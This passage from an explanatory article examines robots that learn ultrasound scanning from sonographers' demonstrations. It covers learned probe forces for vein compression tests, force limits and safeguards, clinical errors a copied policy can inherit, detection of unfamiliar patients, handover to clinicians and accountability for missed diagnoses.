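| Every 20,000 steps | 8.2 | 5.9 | step 35 |
| Every 10,000 steps | 15.3 | 12.3 | step 20 |
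| Every 5,000 steps | 21.5 | 16.2 | step 10 |

Even the lightest coaching nearly quadrupled the number of good images. The paper's abstract reports this as a 74.5% increase, which is the rise divided by the larger figure. The coaching also took little of the expert's time. The policy coached every 20,000 steps settled after about 150,000 steps, which allows for roughly seven interventions. The most heavily coached policy settled after about 100,000 steps, which allows for roughly twenty.

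The reward for the coached policies penalized abrupt changes in pose or force, and the reward for the uncoached policy did not, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the expert's advice. Raina and colleagues also didn't compare coaching with twenty ordinary demonstrations, which might have taken the expert about as long. Practice was slow, taking around eight hours for 200,000 steps.

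Ranking and coaching use the expert differently in this experiment. In ranking, the expert's recordings define a good image and a search program finds how to reach it. When coaching, the expert shows the robot how to reach a good image, but the rating network determines when a correction has succeeded and also counts the good images at the end. Two coaches with different habits might therefore teach different routes to much the same images. The standard for those images would come mainly from whoever labelled the network's training data, and a coach who disagreed with the network's ratings could do little to change the result.

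## How hard to press: learning contact force for vein examinations

In an examination for deep vein thrombosis, a clot in a deep vein, the sonographer presses to test the vein, not just to get a clear image as in the scans described so far. *Imitation Learning of Compression Pattern in Robotic-Assisted Ultrasound Examination* (Dall'Alba, Busellato and colleagues, 2024) describes how the sonographer moves the probe along the vein and pushes down at regular intervals. A healthy vein collapses under the pressure, but a vein containing a clot resists. The clot often doesn't show up in the image, so the result depends on how hard the sonographer pushes.

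If the probe presses too lightly, a healthy vein stays open and looks blocked. *Mistakes and Pitfalls Associated with Two-Point Compression Ultrasound for Deep Vein Thrombosis* (Zitek, Baydoun and colleagues, 2016) compared the results of 288 of these examinations by doctors in training with the radiology department's results. The results disagreed in 22 cases. In two of those cases, the video showed that the trainee had found the vein in the groin but had not pressed hard enough to test it.

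A half-closed vein is also ambiguous, because veins with old clots tend to close partway, according to *When Cancer Clots*, a review of clots in cancer patients. According to *Pediatric emergency medicine point-of-care ultrasound*, an operator can judge the force from the image by pressing until the neighbouring artery starts to narrow.

### How hard people and robots press

Suchoń, Burkacki and colleagues (2025), in *What Ranges of Probe Pressure Are Applied During Ultrasound Examinations*, reviewed 26 studies that measured the force on the probe. The table gives a selection.

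| Examination | Force | Who or what pressed |
|---|---|---|
| Small calf veins, until they collapse | 1.0–1.2 N (medians) | Person |
| Deep leg veins, compression test | 2–10 N | Person |
| Muscle in the abdominal wall | 0.9–5.3 N | Person |
| Carotid artery, stiffness | 1–11 N | Person |
| Thigh, three-dimensional scan | 2–15 N | Robot |
| Liver, fat measurement | 4 N and 30 N | Person with a pressing device |
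| Liver and pancreas of dogs | up to 34.5 N | Robot |

The right force depends on the purpose. The liver measurement worked best at 30 N, but anyone measuring a muscle's thickness has to press lightly to avoid squashing it. Suchoń and colleagues conclude that the studies differ too much to define a force that is safe for everyone. None of the 26 studies reported that pressing caused discomfort, but according to the review's table, only eight recorded anything about patients' or volunteers' comfort, and the study that used 30 N was not one of them.

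The review also cites a 2017 trial as evidence that robotic assistance reduces excessive force. Six people scanned an artificial uterus, and the average force fell from about 20 N by hand to about 5.5 N with a robot arm helping. But those figures measure only the force the person applied. The arm added its own force to spare sonographers from strain, so the probe may have pressed on the artificial uterus as hard as before. A robot that learned only from the person's 5.5 N would press too lightly.

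### From several recordings to one force profile

Dall'Alba and colleagues wanted a robot to learn when to press hard and when to press lightly. In their recording device, the probe sits inside a loose 3D-printed sleeve of the same shape, which the demonstrator holds. The demonstrator's push reaches the probe through a small force sensor, while an optical tracker follows markers on a cap. The researchers mostly refer to "the demonstrator" in the singular and describe this person only as an expert.

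A program first stretches or shrinks the recordings in time so that matching stages line up. It then estimates the average force and the variance at each point along the path by fitting a set of overlapping bell curves to the data, which also gives smooth values between the recorded points. As a simplified example, if five recordings show 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7 N at one point, the mean is 6 N and the variance is 0.8 N².

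The next step uses a method from *Kernelized Movement Primitives* (2017). A kernel is a formula for how similar two inputs are, in this case two probe positions. It equals 1 for the same position and falls towards 0 as the positions move apart. The predicted force at a new position $s^*$ is

$$\mu(s^*) = k^*\,(K + \lambda\Sigma)^{-1}\,\hat\mu$$

where $\hat\mu$ lists the average forces, $\Sigma$ holds their variances, $K$ holds the similarity between every pair of recorded positions, and $k^*$ holds the similarity of the new position to each of them. The setting $\lambda$ controls the smoothing.

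The formula gives nearby points more influence, especially where the demonstrations agreed. Suppose two points lie so close together that their similarity is almost 1. At one the mean is 6 N with a variance of 1, and at the other it is 10 N with a variance of 4. With a small $\lambda$, the prediction between them is

$$\frac{6/1 + 10/4}{1/1 + 1/4} = 6.8 \text{ N}$$

instead of the plain average of 8 N. A hard press that the demonstrator performs inconsistently can therefore come out weaker if the light contact next to it is consistent.

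An engineer can also insert a waypoint, for example 20 N at the place where the robot should compress the vein. The program replaces the nearest recorded point with the waypoint and adjusts the profile around it.

The robot receives only the mean force. In the pressing direction, its controller follows

$$M\ddot{x} + D\dot{x} = F_{\text{target}} - F_{\text{measured}}$$

where $x$ is how far the probe has moved towards the body. The probe behaves like a small mass $M$ in a thick fluid with drag $D$, and comes to rest when the two forces match. With the team's setting of $D = 500$, a shortfall of 5 N moves the probe towards the skin at about 10 mm per second.

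### Phantoms first, then forearms

The demonstrator recorded ten scans on each of two phantoms, and the team used half for training and half for testing. For scans at steady pressure on the stiffer phantom, the robot's typical (root-mean-square) force error was 0.6 N over a shallow vessel and 1.5 N over a deeper one. On the softer phantom, the error was 0.5 to 0.6 N, whether the training recordings came from that phantom or the stiffer one. Applying a constant 6 N, with no learning, gave an error of 0.7 N. A constant 3 N was far from the demonstrator's force but gave the best image-quality scores.

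Learning helped more when the demonstrator stopped partway and squeezed the vessel shut. The learned profile had an error of 3.9 N, compared with 5.1 N for the best hand-written profile, which stepped up to 25 N. This comparison slightly favours the learned profile, because the demonstrator's presses peaked at around 27 N and the team tried no step above 25 N. The presses also exceeded the recording sensor's stated range of 25 N. A sensor at its limit records hard and very hard presses as the same force, which would make both the mean and the variance too low.

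The learned compression averaged nearly 26.5 N, far above the 2–10 N in the table for real leg veins. Suchoń and colleagues list this study's range as 3–14 N, which leaves out the compressions. The phantom may explain part of the difference. In *Measuring the Compression Force Required for Vascular Shortening in Ultrasonic Vascular Models*, Sato and Karino (2022) needed about 1.9 N to halve the width of the vein behind one person's knee, but 2.6 to 7.3 N in four phantoms. A robot taught on a phantom could learn to press much harder than a patient needs.

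Dall'Alba and colleagues next studied forearm scans of five healthy men, with two compressions in each scan. The robot learned from three recordings of each of four men and was tested on the fifth. Its force differed from the demonstrator's recordings by 3.6 to 5.0 N for the first four men and by 5.6 N for the fifth, who was the thinnest. That last error is larger than the average force the demonstrator used between compressions.

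The robot also pressed with around 10 N for part of the scan, whereas the demonstrations cluster around light contact and full compression. Dall'Alba and colleagues suggest that the method was extrapolating, and that the volunteer was nervous and tensed his arm. Averaging the demonstrations is another possible cause, because the compressions did not line up exactly across recordings. If half the recordings show 5 N at some point in the scan and half show 15 N, the mean there is 10 N.

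The biggest gap is that the team didn't report whether the robot closed the vein. They compared forces and two general image scores. The image scores hardly changed when they used a waypoint to limit the phantom compression to 20 N, so the scores can't show whether 20 N was enough. Dall'Alba and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't yet examine patients for thrombosis, and most such clots form in the legs. They imagine a clinician making the first scan and the robot repeating it at follow-up visits, so the robot wouldn't have to use one patient's forces on another.

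### What the variance may mean

Dall'Alba and colleagues suggest that the variance could also set the robot's control parameters. Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2019) did this in *Uncertainty-Aware Imitation Learning using Kernelized Movement Primitives* for a robot that helps a person paint a wooden board. The robot keeps firmly to the learned movement where the demonstrations are similar and yields to a push where they vary. In a simplified, one-direction version of their controller, stiffness is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so tripling the standard deviation reduces the stiffness to a third.

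The robot also yields in places that no demonstration covered, where the predicted variance approaches a fixed value that depends on the program's settings. Yielding is a sensible precaution when a person is working next to the robot, but it could undermine a vein test. If the recordings vary most around the compressions, the robot would be softest where it has to push the vein shut.

Whether the robot should yield depends on why the forces varied. Suppose sonographers A and B each press on the same vein in patients 1 and 2, once per patient. The table shows three possible sets of recordings.

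| | A, patient 1 | A, patient 2 | B, patient 1 | B, patient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force depends on the patient | 4 N | 10 N | 4 N | 10 N |
| Force depends on the sonographer | 4 N | 4 N | 10 N | 10 N |
| Force depends on neither alone | 4 N | 10 N | 10 N | 4 N |

Every row has a mean of 7 N and a standard deviation of 3 N, so a program that pools the recordings learns the same thing from each row. But the consequences of pressing with 7 N depend on why the forces vary. In the first row, 7 N is too light for patient 2 if that vein needs 10 N. In the second, A may be pressing too lightly on everyone, or B too hard. In the third, the difference in force may not matter because 4 N already closes both veins, or both sonographers may be careless.

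Labels showing who scanned whom would distinguish the first two rows, but only if each sonographer scans both patients. If A scanned only patient 1 and B only patient 2, the recordings would show 4 N and 10 N, and either explanation would fit. As in the earlier example of sonographers pressing with 4, 5 and 12 N, the forces alone are also not enough to tell who pressed correctly, so someone has to record whether each press closed the vein.

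There is some evidence for each explanation. Qin and colleagues report that image quality levels off once the force passes a threshold, so variation between compressions may be harmless. Patients also differ. In *Automating Compression Ultrasonography of Human Thigh Tissue and Vessels via Strain Estimation*, Jurkonis, Eitminavičius and colleagues pressed on the thighs of nine healthy volunteers until the tissue had deformed by a set amount. At the highest setting, 11%, the vein narrowed by 30% to 70%. They conclude that a single setting will not suit a whole group. We can learn little from Dall'Alba's recordings about disagreement between sonographers if they came from one person.

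### Safeguards beneath the learned force

A learned policy usually supplies a target, and a separate controller moves the arm to reach it. Force control moves the probe in or out until the measured force matches the target. Jeong and colleagues used this method to hold a constant force on a mannequin, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 N. But when they pushed the surface up quickly with a syringe, the controller reacted too slowly to lower the peak force, and only brought the force back down faster afterwards. A controller that is accurate on a still surface may therefore not protect a patient who moves suddenly.

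Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper attached to a target position. At rest, the force is

$$F = K\,(x_{\text{target}} - x)$$

where $K$ is the stiffness of the virtual spring and $x$ the probe's actual position. With a stiffness of 500 N per metre and a target 10 mm below the resting probe, the force is 5 N. If the patient's leg then rises by 6 mm, it increases to 8 N. The spring softens collisions, but the force changes whenever the patient moves. Force control would instead back away until the force returned to 5 N.

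Some of the cushioning can be mechanical. In *Robotic Ultrasound Scanning End-Effector with Adjustable Constant Contact Force*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mount the probe on a passive mechanism that absorbs changes in force without waiting for a sensor reading, while motors make the larger movements.

A hard cap overrides the policy when the force gets too high. The review *Robotic Ultrasound Imaging* (2023) puts the acceptable maximum at roughly 20 N, depending on the tissue. *Design and Evaluation of a Compliant Quasi Direct Drive End-effector* (2024) reaches a similar figure from pain research. The lowest pain threshold it cites for older adults is 75 kilopascals, and the probe's face measures 38 by 7 mm, so

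$$75{,}000 \text{ Pa} \times 0.038 \text{ m} \times 0.007 \text{ m} \approx 20 \text{ N}$$

If the probe tilts and only half of its face touches the skin, 10 N produces the same average pressure as 20 N across the whole face. A force limit therefore protects the patient less well when contact is uneven. Force can also exceed the limit. In Jeong and colleagues' syringe tests, it did so for 0.12 to 1.19 seconds each time.

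Speed limits reduce the overshoot. *A-SEE2.0* (2025) describes a robot that slows down as the probe nears the body and switches to force control for the scan. A speed limit also helps if the probe loses contact. With Dall'Alba's settings, a probe that slipped off the arm during a 26.5 N compression would speed up to about 53 mm per second, unless something else stopped it. If it then hit tissue that resists with 1 N per millimetre, and the controller took a tenth of a second to react, the force would reach about 5 N in that time.

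Patients can also act as a safeguard. In Bi and colleagues' trials, participants held an emergency-stop button. But a button helps only after something feels wrong, and some patients may put up with pain because they think it is part of the test. A robot can also respond wrongly to a patient's movements. In *Multi-Modal Interaction Control of Ultrasound Scanning Robots with Safe Human Guidance* (2023), a volunteer turned his head to avoid the probe, and the robot restored steady contact with his neck. Restoring contact is useful after an accidental movement, but a patient who turns away may want the scan to stop.

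### Learning a force under a limit

An engineer can also build the limit into the learning. Duan, Yang and colleagues, in *Safe Learning by Constraint-Aware Policy Optimization for Robotic Ultrasound Imaging*, used reinforcement learning to find the best force for scanning the spine of a phantom. Their method looks for a policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\min_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

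where $J$ is the expected total cost of poor images, $J_C$ the expected total of a safety cost and $d$ its limit. The image cost was low when a network could confidently locate part of a vertebra. Confidence rose with force in their tests, so the robot had a reason to keep pressing harder.

Training began with a contact force of 0.5 N and a limit of 10 N at six places on the phantom's back. Ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded the limit at some of these places. The constrained version stayed below the limit, and its final images of the spine were about as good.

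The constraint applies to an expected value, though, so it doesn't by itself rule out a single hard press. If the safety cost were the force itself, nine presses of 8 N and one of 20 N would average 9.2 N and satisfy a limit of 10 N. A robot that scans people would still need a cap on the force of each press.

This approach avoids a demonstrator's habits because it doesn't copy their force. But the robot learns only what its objective measures. An objective based on clear images would not reward pressing a vein closed, so a team working on thrombosis would have to add that reward.

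### Faults that a force cap leaves in place

Suppose a robot has learned from a sonographer with several bad habits, and an engineer adds a cap of 15 N.

| Copied habit | Effect of the cap |
|---|---|
| Presses with 25 N | Limits the force to about 15 N |
| Presses with 4 N on a vein that needs 8 N | None |
| Presses with 12 N on a vein that closes at 3 N | None |
| Leaves long gaps between compressions | None |
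| Compresses the wrong vessel | None |

The cap stops only the first habit. The second is painless, so the patient has no reason to press the stop button, and the force readings look normal. But the vein stays partly open, which makes the test invalid. If someone accepts the partial closing as normal, the examination could miss a clot.

A cap on contact force can also make a healthy vein look blocked. If a patient's vein needs 18 N to close and the cap is 15 N, the robot stops pressing while the vein is still open. Raising the cap would fix this for that patient but allow harder presses on everyone else.

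The ultrasound image is a better check than the force. A robot could press gradually until the vein's walls meet, which would mean the vein is clear at that point. If the neighbouring artery starts to narrow while the vein is still open, the robot would flag a possible clot. If the robot reaches the force cap before either happens, it would report the test as incomplete and call a clinician. The force would then adapt to each patient, so the demonstrator's usual force would matter much less.

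Such a robot has to recognise the vein and the artery reliably while both are changing shape. Dall'Alba's controller doesn't use the ultrasound image, although the team plans to add it. Another option is to leave the pressing to a person. In *Robot-Assisted Deep Venous Thrombosis Ultrasound Examination using Virtual Fixture* (2024), software guides the robot-held probe along the vein while the clinician compresses it.

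## Clinical errors that a policy can copy or fail to notice

A robot can press gently throughout a scan and still miss a tumour. Imagine a 58-year-old woman with cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) who has an ultrasound every six months to check for liver cancer. She is obese, has a scar from an abdominal operation and is sore under her right ribs. A 2 cm tumour is growing at the top of the right side of her liver, just below the diaphragm. The robot that scans her learned from scans of healthy volunteers to find one standard plane of the liver.

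### From first contact to report

As in Bi and colleagues' system, the robot first estimates her skeleton from a photograph and puts the probe at the lower tip of her breastbone. If fat hides the outline of her ribs, the estimate could be a few centimetres off, and the robot measures every later position from that point. The fault would come from the hand-written rule that places the probe, which nobody had checked on enough people like her, and not from the demonstrators. Automatic placement hardly changed success rates in Bi and colleagues' trials, but they report only the participants' heights (160 to 190 cm), not their weights.

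If the demonstrators scanned every volunteer face up, the robot will scan patients that way too, and it may miss a mass that shows up in another position. *Optimizing US for HCC surveillance* (Rodgers, Fetzer and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man with liver disease whose routine scan found no mass. (HCC is hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver.) When he came back three weeks later for another test, a sonographer turned him on his side and saw a solid mass 4.6 cm across at the edge of his liver. More demonstrations in the same position would not correct this fault, because it comes from how the demonstrators scan.

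The robot then reaches its standard plane. In Bi and colleagues' system, the liver target is a view of the left portal vein and its branches, which helps doctors assess the left lobe, but the woman's tumour is on the right. A physician could rate the image five out of five even though it shows no sign of the tumour. The fault is in the training goal, which counts the scan as a success once the robot reaches the plane.

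Bi and colleagues' robot also stops too early, once it finds a single view of the liver, which took 9.5 seconds on average. The protocol that Rodgers and colleagues recommend covers the whole liver, including both edges, and the area below the diaphragm often needs views from between the ribs as well as from beneath them. A policy trained to stop at one plane does not learn to scan these other areas.

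A policy can also learn to stop early from its demonstrators. *Quantitative Approach to Quality Review of Prenatal Ultrasound Examinations* reports on ten sonographers in one practice, whom the researchers picked to illustrate quality problems. Between 13.6% and 83.2% of each sonographer's fetal examinations were incomplete. A fetus in an awkward position can make a complete examination impossible, but five of the ten had significantly higher rates than their colleagues even after adjustment for other factors.

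Finally, rib shadows hide part of the woman's liver, and the robot doesn't ask for help. Under the Australasian Sonographers Association's *Sonography Scope of Practice* (2025), even a newly qualified sonographer is expected to ask a colleague for guidance when images are difficult, and to write down what they could not scan. Bi and colleagues' policy has an output for reaching the target but none for an inadequate view. Their demonstrations all end at the target, so however skilled the demonstrators were, the policy would have no examples of a sonographer giving up or fetching help.

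### Good views and missed diagnoses

A standard plane makes images comparable, but obtaining one does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. *Why are congenital heart defects being missed?* (van Nisselrooij, Teunissen and colleagues, 2020) covers 114 babies in the Netherlands born with a severe heart defect and no other abnormality. The routine scan at about 20 weeks of pregnancy had missed the defect in 58 of them.

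The researchers obtained the original heart images for 45 of the missed cases and 47 of the detected ones. Two specialists, who did not know which defects had been detected, scored four standard views of each heart. The views were adequate overall in 32% of the missed cases and 64% of the detected ones. The researchers then sorted the missed cases by cause. The last column adds what a robot would need to avoid the same miss.

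| Why the sonographer missed the defect | Missed cases | What a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Poor views that did not show the defect clearly | 49% | Practice at adapting to abnormal hearts |
| The defect was visible but nobody recognised it | 31% | Better interpretation, by software or a person |
| Good views in which the heart looked normal | 20% | Different views, or a scan at another time |

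van Nisselrooij and colleagues attribute the first group to a lack of skill in adapting to unusual anatomy. The evidence is suggestive, but a sonographer who noticed something odd would probably have taken more care over the pictures, so good images may partly be a result of detection. In the other two groups, half of the missed cases, better technique in reaching the standard views would not have been enough.

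These sonographers had all passed a national examination, and every two years assessors reviewed three of their scans, chosen at random. About five to eight babies in a thousand have a heart defect, so a random set of three scans includes a defect only about 2% of the time. The reviews therefore mostly test whether a sonographer can image a normal heart. Similarly, a robot trial on healthy volunteers mostly tests whether the robot can image normal anatomy.

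Some abnormalities don't appear in the standard views. *Undetected cases after implementation of first‐trimester anomaly scan in low‐risk population* looked at fetal abnormalities that a nationwide early scan in the Netherlands had missed. One reason it gives for undetectable heart defects is that the protocol did not include the planes that would have shown them. A robot that copied the protocol perfectly would still miss those defects.

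According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 60–80% of errors in reading medical images are failures to notice something that is visible in hindsight, and the rest are misinterpretations. In the case of the 63-year-old man, the first set of images contained a dark patch at the edge of the liver that may have been the mass, but nobody followed it up at the time. Rodgers and colleagues also describe a radiologist who noticed that a patient's images did not show a normal portal vein and asked for more images, which revealed a tumour growing inside the vein.

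Sonographers often have to decide whether to extend a scan when they find something unexpected. Obeid, Galen and Jensen (2022) report in *Incidental Findings in POCUS* that 1.6% to 26% of bedside scans turn up something unrelated to the patient's complaint. The figure depends on the hospital, the operator's experience and how often people record such findings. A policy could learn to extend a scan only if its demonstrations included unexpected findings, and scans of a handful of healthy volunteers will provide few.

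### Who was in the training data

Bi and colleagues used five volunteers for each abdominal task and 16 test participants, and either group could easily have included nobody who was hard to scan. Suppose one person in 20 has a feature that makes scanning difficult, such as a liver high under the ribs. A random group of five has a 77% chance of including nobody with that feature, and a random group of 16 has a 44% chance. Volunteers are not a random group, and people with serious illness or pain are probably rarer among them than in a hospital. Bi and colleagues leave tests on patients with disease to future work. The Wuhan group's kidney model learned from scans of people with a wider range of ages and builds, but another kidney robot learned from scans of a single young man.

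**Obesity** is the best-studied difficulty. Rodgers and colleagues report that 5–20% of patients having these liver checks may get a scan that doesn't show the liver clearly enough, and that the risk is highest in people with a body mass index above 35. In one study they cite, ultrasound found 27% of liver cancers when visibility was severely limited, compared with over 75% otherwise. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* adds that image-reading software is least likely to work as well as it did in development for the patients whose scans most often fail.

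Zheng, Geale and colleagues (2026), in *A Robotic Ultrasound System for Automated Abdominal Aorta Screening*, tested a programmed robot on ten healthy volunteers, only one of whom had a high body mass index (33). In that person's scan, a clinician accepted just over 70% of the frames between the aorta's first appearance and the point where it forks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one sweep of one person. Zheng and colleagues intend the robot for routine screening and would leave the hardest patients to experienced clinicians, so someone has to identify those patients.

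Scars have received less attention. In van Nisselrooij and colleagues' study, the mother had previously had abdominal surgery in 9 of 27 missed cases and 4 of 42 detected ones. Scar tissue could plausibly weaken the ultrasound signal, but surgical history was missing for 39% of the women, so the difference may not be real.

Pain and breathlessness can keep a patient from cooperating with a scan. For the liver and gallbladder demonstrations, Bi and colleagues asked volunteers to take a deep breath and hold it to keep the organs still. Rodgers and colleagues describe a man in hospital with liver failure who could neither hold his breath nor change position. His scan showed nothing suspicious, but a few months later, when he was well enough to come in as an outpatient, another scan found a 2.3 cm cancer. A policy trained only on held breaths has no examples of a moving liver, and Bi and colleagues'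 robot can't yet ask a patient to breathe in.

**Unusual anatomy** caused a fixed path to fail in the carotid trials described earlier, even in healthy people. It is even harder to cover by recruiting volunteers because each variation may be rare. A team could recruit patients with known abnormalities, but the demonstrator would know what to look for, so the recordings might not show how a sonographer responds to a surprise.

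### Is copying accepted practice a safe default?

A developer might answer that no training set covers everything and that imitation is still the most cautious way to build a scanning robot. The argument has four premises:

1. Health services already accept the way trained sonographers scan, and its risks are well known.
2. The demonstrations are a fair sample of that practice.
3. The learned policy does much the same as the demonstrations.
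4. The robot will scan similar patients for similar purposes.

If all four are true, the robot should be about as safe as the people it copied, without anyone having to prove that each movement is right. This argument has some merit, because a robot that invents its own technique to maximise a score might do something no clinician has ever tried on a patient, and a supervising sonographer would find it harder to tell when such a robot was going wrong.

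Accepted practice differs between sites, contrary to the first premise. The clinician in Zheng and colleagues' study measured the aorta from the leading edge of one wall to the leading edge of the other. The British screening programme recommends measuring between the inner edges, which gives a result about 1 mm smaller. If a clinic follows up every aorta of 30 mm or more, a robot that learned the inner-edge method could clear a patient whose aorta would measure 30.5 mm by the leading-edge method. Both methods are acceptable, but a threshold based on one may not suit the other.

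Other differences in practice affect how many cancers operators find. Rodgers and colleagues cite a hospital that compared a general abdominal scan with one focused on the liver. Patients and operator experience were similar in both groups, but operators who had four hours of training in the focused method found significantly more liver cancers. Both kinds of scan were accepted practice, so a robot's performance could depend on which one its developers recorded. Professional guidance also allows variation, with the British Medical Ultrasound Society (BMUS, 2026) advising clinicians to adapt how they handle incidental findings to local circumstances and clinical judgement.

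Experts can also share an error. Drukker, Droste and colleagues (2020), in *Expected‐value bias in routine third‐trimester growth scans*, tracked the eyes of 16 sonographers and doctors as they measured fetuses. While an operator adjusts the measuring marks, the machine shows the fetal age that the current measurement suggests. In 91.4% of measurements, the operators looked at that figure before saving. They moved the marks towards the age they expected in 47.7% of measurements and away from it in 19.7%. This bias can make a fetus that is growing too slowly look more normal than it is.

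Years of experience made no significant difference to how often operators looked, so recruiting more senior demonstrators might not help. The measurements also varied less after operators had looked, so any method that favours consistent demonstrators would tend to reward this habit. *Transforming obstetric ultrasound into data science* describes how the same research project recorded operators' gaze, speech and probe movements to build computer models of expert scanning. Those recordings include these biased measurements.

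The third premise is doubtful because scanning is only part of what a sonographer does. The Australasian Sonographers Association expects sonographers to take the patient's history, ask about pain, watch for discomfort and keep checking that the patient is willing to continue. In the invented case, the sonographer would know that the patient has cirrhosis and that her last scan was poor, and would hear her say where it hurts. A robot that copies only the movements misses all of this. In accepted practice, a clinician also reviews the findings and can ask for more images.

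The fourth premise fails whenever a robot trained on healthy volunteers scans sick patients. Doctors also apply evidence from one population to another. *Patient centered HCC surveillance* points out that support for regular liver scans in the United States comes largely from a trial in China, where few participants had obesity or cirrhosis. But American sonographers can adjust to the patients they meet, and researchers have since measured how much worse the scans are in patients with these conditions.

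### Comparing robots with human sonographers

A defender of the robot can accept all these objections and reply that it should be compared with human sonographers, who also miss a great deal, rather than with perfect scanning. In van Nisselrooij and colleagues' sample, Dutch screening missed half of the severe heart defects, although the Netherlands has one of the world's highest detection rates. A large analysis cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* found that ultrasound alone detects 47% of early liver cancers. In a town without a sonographer, the alternative to an imperfect robot may be a long wait or no scan.

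The reply is sound, but the comparisons so far don't show whether a robot would find more disease. Lin and colleagues concluded that their programmed robot was more reproducible than the eight doctors described earlier, but all the scans were of phantoms. They also cite a thyroid study in which the error in volume measurements was 8.23% for a robot and 20.85% for physicians. A trial would need about 385 patients with tumours in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase from 50% to 60% in the share of tumours found.

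Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors are distributed. If one of a hospital's 20 sonographers never checks the top of the liver, about 5% of patients are affected, but if a robot learns from that sonographer and replaces all 20, the same omission affects every patient.

Repeat scans make the difference larger. Suppose each scan has a 53% chance of missing an early tumour, and the tumour doesn't grow between scans. If the misses are independent, two scans both miss it in $0.53^2 = 28\%$ of patients. A robot that always overlooks the same places would miss it in 53% of patients however often it repeated the scan. Human misses are not fully independent, because some livers are hard for any sonographer to see clearly, but a different sonographer may look in places the first one overlooked.

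### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

A robot can limit these errors by detecting when a patient differs from those in its training data and handing over to a person. Qin and colleagues say that for scanning to be clinically acceptable, the robot must monitor its own uncertainty and use tested methods to detect and recover from failures.

A common approach is to compress each observation into a list of numbers $z$ and measure how far it lies from the training data:

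$$d = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the training lists and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary. If each list holds a single number, $d$ is the distance from the average in standard deviations. If the robot usually reaches the liver after moving 80 mm, with a standard deviation of 10 mm, a patient whose liver is still out of sight at 120 mm scores 4. An engineer picks a limit, say 3, above which the robot stops and calls someone.

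Another approach trains several policies on the same data, each with different random initial weights. If they recommend similar movements, the situation is probably familiar. If one recommends moving left and another right, the robot should pause, although they may also differ because there are two equally good ways around a rib.

Neither method can be relied on to catch a copied error. If all the demonstrators skipped the top of the liver, a scan that skips it will be close to the training data, and every policy will agree. A small tumour may also change too few pixels to make an image look unusual. Both methods are better suited to detecting strange anatomy and poor contact than the demonstrators' bad habits.

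An image-quality score can miss clinical errors. In Zheng and colleagues' study, several frames scored highly because they were bright and clear, although the probe had not yet reached the aorta. Bi and colleagues describe the score that picks their best frame as a preference among images from one scan, not a measure of clinical quality, so the best image from a bad scan can still be useless.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have anatomy the robot can't handle, and the alarm goes off for 90% of them and for 5% of the other 980. It catches 18 of the 20 but also goes off for 49 patients whom the robot could have scanned. Only 27% of the alarms are correct, and staff who see mostly false ones may start to dismiss the alarms.

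Liver screening already has a rule for deciding when a scan was not good enough, and a robot could use a similar one. In the system Rodgers and colleagues describe, the examiner grades visibility as A, B or C. A patient whose scan gets a C has another ultrasound within three months or switches to a different kind of imaging. More than half of C grades improve at follow-up, but improvement is much less likely after two in a row. For the invented patient, a robot could map which parts of the liver it had imaged clearly and report the gap under the diaphragm. This check would work even if every demonstrator had skipped the same place, because it compares the scan with the whole organ instead of with the demonstrations.

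### Handing back control

Zheng and colleagues' robot already pauses for some mechanical problems. It stopped when the chosen area was out of reach, and when its force sensor disconnected, it waited for the connection to return. For clinical problems, the robot should also reduce the pressure, keep the images it has, and report what it was trying to image and what it could not image. Otherwise the clinician has to start again or, worse, may assume that the robot had finished the earlier parts of the scan.

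Handover also requires someone nearby who can scan well. If robots take all the routine cases, sonographers will get less practice and see mainly the hardest patients. In van Nisselrooij and colleagues' study, sonographers who performed more scans a year obtained better views of the heart. Rodgers and colleagues describe a training programme that improved the quality of liver scans, but a year later it had fallen back towards its earlier level. A hospital may therefore have to reserve some routine scans for sonographers so that they remain good enough to take over.

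### Who answers for a copied error

The Australasian Sonographers Association holds sonographers responsible for their acts, omissions and decisions. If a sonographer missed the invented patient's tumour because they never looked under the diaphragm, they could be asked why. If a robot missed it for the same reason, the omission might trace back to a demonstrator who, years earlier, was scanning a healthy volunteer and had no reason to look for cancer.

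Blaming that demonstrator would be unfair unless they had agreed that their scans were suitable for teaching cancer checks. The developer chose the demonstrators, the volunteers and the definition of success, and is best placed to find a habit that runs through the recordings. The hospital decided to use the robot on patients with cirrhosis, and the clinician who signed the report accepted the images. Regulatory clearance affects whether a company may sell the robot, but it doesn't settle how these people should share responsibility for a missed tumour.

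In Qin and colleagues' account of semi-autonomous systems, the physician still decides whether the images are good enough and remains responsible for the diagnosis. This is reasonable if the physician can see what the robot left out. A physician who receives one excellent image of the left lobe cannot know that the robot never imaged the top of the right lobe. Holding that physician solely responsible would leave the robot's error uncorrected for the next patient.

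The Association requires written agreements about accountability when sonographers take on duties beyond their usual role, and hospitals could do the same for robots. An agreement could make the developer responsible for faults in the training data, the hospital for choosing which patients the robot scans, and the clinician for reviewing a complete record of what the robot did and didn't image. The developer would also have to keep the demonstrations and record which ones each version of the policy learned from. If a tumour were found in an area the robot had not scanned, investigators could then check whether the demonstrators had skipped that area too, and the hospital could recall other patients with the same gap in their scans.

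## ARTHUR, a hand-scanning robot cleared for clinical use

ARTHUR is an ultrasound robot that scans the finger, hand and wrist joints of people who have or may have arthritis. A companion program called DIANA scores the images. ARTHUR's maker, ROPCA, is a Danish company that grew out of the University of Southern Denmark and Odense University Hospital. ROPCA has had permission to sell the robot in Europe since 2022, and in June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for the American market.

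Rheumatoid arthritis inflames the lining of the joints. The lining looks thickened on ordinary greyscale ultrasound, and Doppler ultrasound, which detects movement, shows extra blood flow in it. Doctors score each sign from 0 (none) to 3 (severe) in each joint.

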